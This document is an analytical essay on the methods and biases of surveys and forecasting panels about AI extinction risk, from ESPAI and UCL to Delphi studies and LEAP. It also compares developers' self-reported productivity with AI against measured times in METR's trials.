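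The median probability that ESPAI respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of authors from two of the same conferences found a median of 2%, with 524 of the 2,652 people contacted (20%) taking part. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that Zhang and colleagues' question was similar but not identical to ESPAI's. The 5% is therefore stable for one set of questions, but a modest change in the wording or the sample may more than halve it.

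### Two dates for the same event

ESPAI's forecasts of when AI will match humans vary greatly with wording. One random group estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another estimated when they would do so in every occupation (full automation of labour). An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

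| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after estimates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, so many may have been thinking of their own profession.

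The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For machines that can do every task, the first format put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The organisers don't know which is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 depends on that weighting, since the first format alone would have given about 2040 and the second about 2057. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

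The change between surveys is more trustworthy than any single date, because each wave used the same question formats. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the equivalent date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Even the 2023 format that produced the later forecast gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The organisers added four venues in 2023, but these made almost no difference to the date for every task. Researchers clearly expected these milestones sooner in 2023 than in 2022, though the survey can't establish the dates they expected to within a few decades.

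### People who started and left

Critics have suggested that researchers who find extinction far-fetched quit the survey when the subject comes up, leaving the worried ones to answer. Grace replies that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. If the missing 5% were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the direct question, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%.

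That answers the criticism for 2023 but not for 2022, when only 73% finished. In 2022, 559 of 738 respondents answered the general question, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share fell to 38% in 2023. If all 179 people who didn't answer in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the true share that year was 36%, so drop-out alone could have produced the apparent fall. The mean answer to the direct question about AI advances was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, which doesn't suggest that researchers had become less worried.

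Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have given less than 5% on the general question, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. This assumption is extreme because they could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction.

### The 85% who did not answer

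The larger gap is between the people who responded and the 85% who didn't. On the general question, 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, which is about 1,000 people, or 5.5% of everyone with a working address. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the true share could be anywhere from 5.5%, if none of them would have given at least 10%, to about 91%, if all of them would have.

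The survey still gives a useful lower limit. About 1,000 people who had published at leading AI venues put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, which refutes the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. Grace gives this as a main reason for running the survey.

To go further, a reader has to consider how much more willing worried researchers were to answer. If they were k times as likely to respond as the others, then

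true share = observed share / (observed share + k × (1 − observed share))

| Response rate of worried researchers relative to others | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times | 31% | 17% |
| 5 times | 22% | 11% |

("Worried" here means giving at least the percentage in the column heading.)

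The median falls below 5% once the ratio of willingness to respond passes about 1.4, which isn't a large difference. The organisers compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents using public information and found demographic gaps of about that size. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. These gaps probably had little effect on the median, because industry and academic researchers had the same median and women were only about a tenth of the population. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave higher risk estimates, so that gap lowers the result.

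The organisers can compare the jobs and citation counts of respondents and non-respondents, but not their opinions. Researchers who were more concerned about AI could plausibly have been 1.4 times as likely to respond as others, since people who take talk of advanced AI seriously may be a little keener to spend 16 minutes on "the future of AI progress". It is hard to believe they were five times as likely, because the invitation didn't mention risk and offered everyone the same payment. The survey is therefore good evidence that a substantial minority of researchers, probably at least one in six, saw a 10% or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome. It is much weaker evidence that the median for the whole field was 5% rather than 2% or 3%.

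*Scientific American* reports a different objection in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to the survey, as Mitchell generally does with requests for extra work from strangers. Mitchell suspects that junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard" are more likely to reply. Mitchell is right about junior people, since authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But 59% of these highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Time in the field made more difference, with a share of 48% among respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their current area, which puts their median just under 5%.

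Mitchell also criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. No analysis of the existing answers can correct for this omission. The results describe authors at six technical venues, and people who study the social effects of AI might well answer differently.

Some researchers don't respond because of their opinions. In the 2024 wave, AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 did. Two of them mentioned, among other reasons, consequences they wanted to prevent, such as the use of the results to argue for slowing AI. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to establish how common this is. If 10% of non-respondents in 2023 had such objections and would all have given less than 5%, while the rest resembled the respondents, 53% of the whole population would give at least 5%, and the median would still be at least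 5%. If 16% had such objections, the median would fall below 5%.

The phrase "tens of thousands" also suggests that the 2024 response rate was no more than about 8%, since 1,580 people answered. If so, differences between the 2023 and 2024 results could arise because a different kind of researcher replied.

### The same answer from people who had not thought about it

Grace's main argument that self-selection did not bias the results uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% said "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability given to extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the most interested respondents don't account for the headline figure.

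The argument makes it unlikely that campaigners dominated the responses, but it doesn't rule out the milder kind of selection in the table above, since the people who had thought little about the subject had also chosen to answer. Campaigners are also unlikely to have dominated because, in 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

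But the defence raises a doubt about construct validity. The questionnaire's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who had thought so little about the question give the same median as everyone else, the 5% may be what a cautious person writes when asked about an unlikely disaster, rather than a conclusion drawn from knowledge of AI. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a higher median of 9%. Thinking may have changed their minds, or worry may have led them to think, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge about a similar pattern.

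One published breakdown by how much respondents had thought about the subject seems to contain an error. It reports that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought about it a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, as did 34% of the 621 who had thought about it little. That would be about 1,000 people, nearly everyone in the survey who gave 10% or more, which leaves almost none among those who had thought about it a moderate amount. Another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them gave more than 10%. The 5% median among people who had thought little does not depend on the faulty figures.

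### Percentages or one in X

An experiment on members of the public suggests that a question's format can change answers about extinction far more than anything in ESPAI. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate the risk in two ways. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A factor of exactly a million would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

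The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it doesn't show which change lowered the numbers. It also doesn't show that the lower numbers are better. A list of only rare events suggests to respondents that the right answer is a low probability, and a blank box for a percentage may suggest a whole number between 0 and 100. The result shows that many of these graduates had no stable probability in mind for either question to measure.

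Grace gives several reasons to think that researchers' answers are sounder. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would answer 5%. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and these can't all be poorly expressed tiny probabilities. As far as Grace knows, the effect has appeared only once. People who have thought more about AI risk also give higher numbers, even though they have presumably encountered other examples of rare events.

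The point about whole numbers is reasonable, but it assumes that respondents have a tiny probability in mind and report it badly. If they have only a vague sense that catastrophe is possible, the answer format may produce the number, and they could as easily choose 5% as 1%. The higher figures among people who have thought more may reflect the same selection effect as before. How a question is asked also affects researchers' answers, as their higher answers for loss of control show, but that effect raised the mean by only about three percentage points, which is tiny compared with a factor of a million.

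AI Impacts could settle much of this with a small change to its survey. It already randomises the format of its questions about dates, and more than 2,600 people answered a direct question about extinction in 2023. Giving half of respondents a "1 in X" format, with examples ranging from a coin toss to a lightning strike, would show whether the format changes researchers' estimates. Until someone runs that test, the share of researchers who see a serious risk deserves more confidence than any particular probability.

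### A larger survey with a lower response rate

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in summer 2024 and reported the results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Over 4,000 people answered, about 50% more than in ESPAI's 2023 wave. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), the team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3% named existential risk. A member of the team drew a conclusion similar to that headline in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

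The question doesn't support either headline because it allowed only one answer, so it measured what worries people most. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of human extinction may still worry more about fake news because it is already happening. Similarly, far more US voters called extinction likely than ranked AI among their top issues. Intelligibberish's text is more accurate than its title, since it says almost nobody ranks existential risk as their top concern.

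When ESPAI respondents rated 11 worrying scenarios, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh in the organisers' ranking by extreme concern. Tech Brew (2025), apparently describing the UCL survey, also puts misinformation first, at 77%, and reports that 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks and 9% more risks than benefits. In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. In both surveys, researchers were mostly optimistic and most worried about present harms. The results on extinction seem to conflict because ESPAI asked for its probability and the UCL survey asked for respondents' single greatest worry.

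Grace argues that the UCL survey used a weaker method. It had a 4% response rate, its population wasn't chosen transparently, and it apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. Grace also says that the report doesn't appear to describe any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.

Non-response bias is the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference between respondents and non-respondents. That share is 96% for the UCL survey and 85% for ESPAI, so if the difference were equally large in both, ESPAI's bias would be only about 11% smaller. ESPAI's main advantages are the steps that should keep the difference small, such as the payment and the vague invitation, and the comparison with non-respondents, which partly checks whether it is small. The UCL survey's extra respondents don't make up for these advantages, because they only reduce random error, which was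 already under three percentage points for ESPAI's question about AI advances.

Organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a question adapted from ESPAI (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer before the event was in the range of 40% to 60%, compared with 5% among researchers. The passage of time and changes to the question may explain some of the gap, but much of it must come from self-selection, since people chose to attend because of the subject.

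*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". The ESPAI results suggest that it was already more widespread in 2023, when 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 38% said faster progress would.

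The rise from 35% to more than half could reflect a change in opinion over three eventful years. If opinion had not changed, the rise could only have happened if supporters of a slowdown had become almost twice as likely to reply, relative to everyone else. That would be a large shift in who answers, so some of the change in opinion is probably real. But the questions also differ. ESPAI asked which pace would make researchers most optimistic, and its slowest option was "much slower", so respondents could not choose a complete stop.

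## Panels of experts chosen by the organisers

AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published at certain venues. Other surveys of informed opinion start with a smaller group, whose members are chosen by the organisers or select themselves. Respondents in some of these surveys put the chance of catastrophe at several times the 5% median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and much of the difference probably comes from who took part.

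### Three groups and three questions

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. A month later, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people who work on AI.

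| Group | Recruitment | Answers | What the question measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | Invited to the summit | 59 | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | Chose to attend | 89 of about 180 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | Median in the 40–60% band |
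| Field's AI experts | Email to 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference | 111 | Agreement that catastrophic AI risks are "generally overstated" | 43% agree |

The questions were worded too differently for the two probabilities to be compared directly. The safety leaders' question didn't mention AI, so their answers also cover nuclear war and pandemics. People answering the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out one of the main reasons for optimism. They also chose from seven bands, with 40–60% in the middle, so someone with no firm view who picked the middle band would have given a probability 8 to 12 times the researchers' median.

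Another question in the Harvard survey isolates the effect of recruitment better, because two other surveys used the same wording. The question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI improved a lot between these surveys, but that alone is unlikely to explain the roughly 53-point gap between the undergraduates and an audience that came mostly from outside academia.

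The talk affected the results less than the choice to attend did. After the talk, 29 of the 89 people gave a higher probability, six gave a lower one, and the mean rose by about six points. Some may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who gave the talk and then co-wrote the paper.

Despite their shared background, the safety leaders gave estimates from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. As in the AI Impacts survey, combining extinction and disempowerment hides what respondents expect to happen.

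Critics of the summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views. They also pointed out that widely read memos for the event had argued for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and that 43 of the 59 respondents supported this. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the survey covered one network of people, and other groups that worry about AI might have set different priorities.

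### Why Field's experts disagree

Field found two clusters of beliefs. The first is that AI is a controllable tool, that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems won't have goals of their own, and that people can always switch them off. The second is that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive for self-preservation, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

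The clusters are groups of statements, so they don't show that experts fall into two camps. Field linked two statements when the answers correlated at 0.25 or more, so one answer may explain as little as 6% of the variation in the other. The same pattern could appear if experts' views lay on a single scale from relaxed to worried, with many people in the middle. Many respondents held mixed views. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

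A panel's average answer depends on its mix of professions. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, which is slight agreement. A panel with equal numbers from the three groups would average 2.80, which is slight disagreement. The published averages for safety researchers suggest that there were only seven of them, and most came from one fellowship programme.

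Field reports that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, and concludes that better communication should start with those concepts. The paper gives inconsistent figures for familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find some of the same steps useful, such as keeping themselves running. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but a table implies that 37% knew at least a little about it.

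Even if the relationship is real, its direction is unclear, since people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. Before the talk, people in the Harvard audience who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as newcomers. This is probably another selection effect, like the one in surveys that include only AI users, because newcomers who spend an evening on a talk about extinction are likely to be worried already.

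### The Delphi method and what feedback does

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show them an anonymised summary of everyone's answers and reasons and let them revise their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 such studies on the future of AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025.

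Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues emailed people from their own database and asked participants to nominate colleagues. These two routes produced 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys (20%). The other participants, about 109, came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, so their response rate is unknown. Of all participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

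This definition of an expert favours people who are worried about AI, because few people spend years working on dangers they consider trivial. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may also be more worried than other experts. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company.

Feedback can increase agreement for good reasons, such as correcting a participant's misreading of a definition or introducing new evidence, but people may also drift towards the majority. Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to a famous colleague, but participants still saw charts of how everyone else had answered.

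Suppose that ratings are normally distributed around the median, with a standard deviation of one point. After each of two rounds of feedback, everyone moves their rating a quarter of the way towards the median. The standard deviation falls to 0.56, and the share of ratings within a point of the median rises from 68% to 92%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Dropout can have a similar effect if the people who disagree most leave.

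In later rounds, the survey software filled in each person's earlier answers. That probably reduced drift by making it easy to leave a rating alone, but it also means that people may have left ratings unchanged without reconsidering them. To separate learning from conformity, researchers could ask a random half of a panel to answer again without seeing anyone else's views.

Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% (50% in their supplementary material) were exactly on it. They found consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating of vulnerability was 5, the top of the scale, but in only 14% of cases where it was 3. They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but their rule favours this result. A median of 5 means that at least half of the ratings are 5, so the second condition is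 already nearly met, whereas a median of 3 is possible even if few people chose 3.

The ranking of risks by severity is less informative than it looks. The top five, led by dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics, had nearly identical average scores, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves experts on, so different people judged each risk. Just 34 people estimated the chance that environmental harm would become catastrophic if governments and companies take pragmatic measures. Their estimate was 12%, as high as for any other risk.

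All 272 experts also named their three greatest concerns in a separate question, and the resulting order differed from the ranking by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and two risks tied for fourth at 21.6%, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance. If experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity.

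The most quoted result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as a worldwide loss of privacy. An expert who expects very costly fraud and one who expects an engineered pandemic could therefore give the same answer. The study is a useful guide to what people who work on AI risk worry about, but not to the views of AI researchers in general.

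### Forecasting panels

Organisers of forecasting panels also choose the members, but they ask about events that will eventually either happen or not. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests) for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

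Saeri and colleagues give the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as roughly 3%, but estimates ranged from one in a million or lower to 37%, even without the most extreme 5% at each end. Superforecasters and experts also differed. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while experts gave 45.5%, although at most 15 experts answered. Forecasts closed at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the tournament is now mainly of historical interest.

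Its successor is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in 2025 and surveys roughly every month. At its public launch, LEAP had 339 experts (119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The table gives spring 2026 results from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

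| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI-driven event kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year when AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI's impact on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Superforecasters were more cautious than experts in the 2022 tournament, but in this panel they expect faster progress and a higher chance of a harmful event. The type of expert the institute invites seems to matter less. In the first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between the four expert groups showed a significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Economists and industry staff therefore gave broadly similar forecasts, but the groups are small, so real differences are hard to detect.

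Comparing LEAP with the Delphi study suggests that the Delphi experts are more pessimistic. LEAP's experts put the chance of a major harmful event at 62%, and the chance that it happens by 2031, if it happens, at 25%. The overall chance by 2031 is therefore about 16%. The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030, even though their threshold was a million deaths and LEAP's was 50. Some of the gap must come from how the Delphi study measured risk, since it also counted intangible harms and used the mean, which a few high answers can raise.

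LEAP can measure changes in opinion more reliably than surveys that recruit new people each time. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth waves, 15% raised their estimate of AI's impact by more than one point on a ten-point scale and 11% lowered it by more than one point. The experts' average rose by 0.20 over nine months. A survey with new respondents could easily show a change that size because different people answered.

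LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI is also easy to misread, because it applies only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2058.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), contained a more serious mistake. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days and develops new cures for cancer. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

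Readers pointed out two errors. A scenario can be the best match without coming true, for example if AI falls somewhat short of the rapid description but is closer to it than to the moderate one. More importantly, the panellists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think that candidate has a 90% chance of winning.

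If a panellist's answer is the average share they expect, then

predicted share = p × share if progress is rapid + (1 − p) × share if it isn't

where p is the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is sure that everyone will recognise rapid progress, and that nobody will see it when it hasn't happened, can answer 23% and mean a probability of 23%. Someone who expects 60% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't would give the same answer with a probability of 33%. And a panellist who thinks rapid progress is impossible, but expects 23% of colleagues to be impressed anyway, would also answer 23%.

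The institute corrected the report and its online summary, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction matters for estimates of risk. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. If every other future is treated as slow, a 23% chance of rapid progress makes the overall risk 3.8%, and a 50% chance makes it 6%. The 2025 question doesn't establish which probability to use, because it measured what experts expected panellists to choose.

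The choice of panellists also affects this question twice, because the same panel makes the forecasts and later decides what happened. The AGI question avoids the original error by asking directly for a probability, but a panel vote still settles it.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog post on the fifth wave left out important nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how people see their advantage over AI.

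### What chosen panels can show

A purposive panel can give reasons as well as numbers. LEAP's first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation, which show why people disagree. Saeri and colleagues published experts' comments on every risk, including objections to the survey's categories. A random sample of AI researchers with 16 minutes to respond would be unlikely to explain who should be liable for a biased hiring system.

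Some questions also need knowledge that few people have. Saeri and colleagues chose risk specialists because they doubted that generalist forecasters could tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a good reason to ask specialists how a particular harm might happen, but a weaker reason to let them rank their own subject against others, since people tend to choose subjects they consider important.

A selected sample can also refute a general claim. The safety leaders' estimates varied widely, so even people who work on existential risk, and often know one another, don't agree on its size. Their median of 25% is also a rough upper guide, because a broader sample of researchers would probably give a lower figure if asked the same question.

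The best defence of forecasting panels is that researchers can score their predictions. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 60% chance scores 0.16, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. With enough scored questions, readers can give more weight to the forecasters who have been more accurate, however the organisers recruited them.

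Early scores suggest that panels have been too cautious about AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. In LEAP's eighth wave, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success would be 3.4 hours long. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours in May, while the survey was still open.

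Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress, as they did on one benchmark in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The report also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 made bolder predictions about benchmarks, so benchmark results are some evidence of whose longer-term dates to trust. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way, and skill at predicting software benchmarks may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

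Scoring also requires precise definitions, which can exclude events that most people would count. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

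The Delphi study's forecasts can be checked too. Its experts estimated each risk's probability of becoming catastrophic by 2030. Their estimates for the five most severe risks add up to 90 percentage points. They gave another 13 risks at least 10% each and the other six at least 5% each. Together, these figures imply that the expected number of catastrophic risks by 2030 is at least 2.5 out of 24. This holds even if the risks are related, although a single disaster could count towards several of them.

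## Self-reported productivity compared with timed work and official records

Researchers can't yet check most forecasts about AI's long-term effects, but they can check what people say AI does for their own work, either by timing the work or by matching people's answers to payroll data.

### Developers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 that collected developers' self-reports and also timed their work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers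 then randomly decided whether to allow AI for it. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
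| Recorded times | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

On these figures, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the developers believed afterwards that it had taken 48. They thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

The recorded times are also self-reports, because the developers logged how long they spent on each task. As a partial check, the researchers labelled 128 screen recordings and discarded 54, in some cases because the recording and the log differed by more than 20%. Because tasks were randomly assigned, careless logging would create a false slowdown only if it differed between tasks where AI was allowed and other tasks. It could have differed slightly, since developers were idle for a larger share of their time when they could use AI,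 and some may not have counted the waiting as work.

The same developers were good at forecasting how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the recorded time at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But to estimate how much AI had sped them up, they had to imagine how long the same tasks would have taken without it. Some told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, so their estimates of speed may partly reflect ease. The experts, who hadn't used AI on these tasks, overestimated its benefit even more, which suggests that a common expectation about AI also shaped the developers' answers.

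The trial had only 16 developers, who worked on large, mature projects they knew well, where AI could help least. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI slows down developers in general.

### When developers won't work without AI

The slowdown found in the 2025 trial is now out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. The trial still matters because its measurements showed that people who had spent many hours with a tool were wrong about whether it was speeding them up.

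METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR calls these figures an unreliable signal and thinks they probably understate the benefit. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

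Withholding a small share of tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time for 20% of a developer's tasks and saves 4% on the rest. If the developer submits only the rest, the measured saving is 4%, but the average across all tasks, if they are equally long, is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%.

The second trial therefore can't show whether the gap between felt and measured speed has narrowed. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had measured the same quantity in the same people with both a survey and a field experiment, so the 39-point gap rests on 16 developers. It fits other evidence that people judge their own work with AI poorly, such as the essay experiment in which self-rated critical thinking barely changed when essay quality did. The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence, so it isn't a reliable basis for correcting other surveys.

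### Speed and value

Even accurate reports of speed may not measure what an employer or a government wants to know. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, while three differently worded questions about value gave medians of 1.4 to 2 times.

An invented example shows how both can be true. With AI, a researcher finishes a normal 40-hour week's work in 30 hours and spends the other 10 building data displays that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 130 hours without AI, so the researcher can honestly report a speed-up of 3.25 times. But if the displays are only a convenience, together worth a tenth as much as the core work, the week's output is worth 1.1 times what the researcher would have produced without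 AI.

METR found reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know the results of the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though they may have overreacted to it or may do different work. METR also examined seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain on at least two of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

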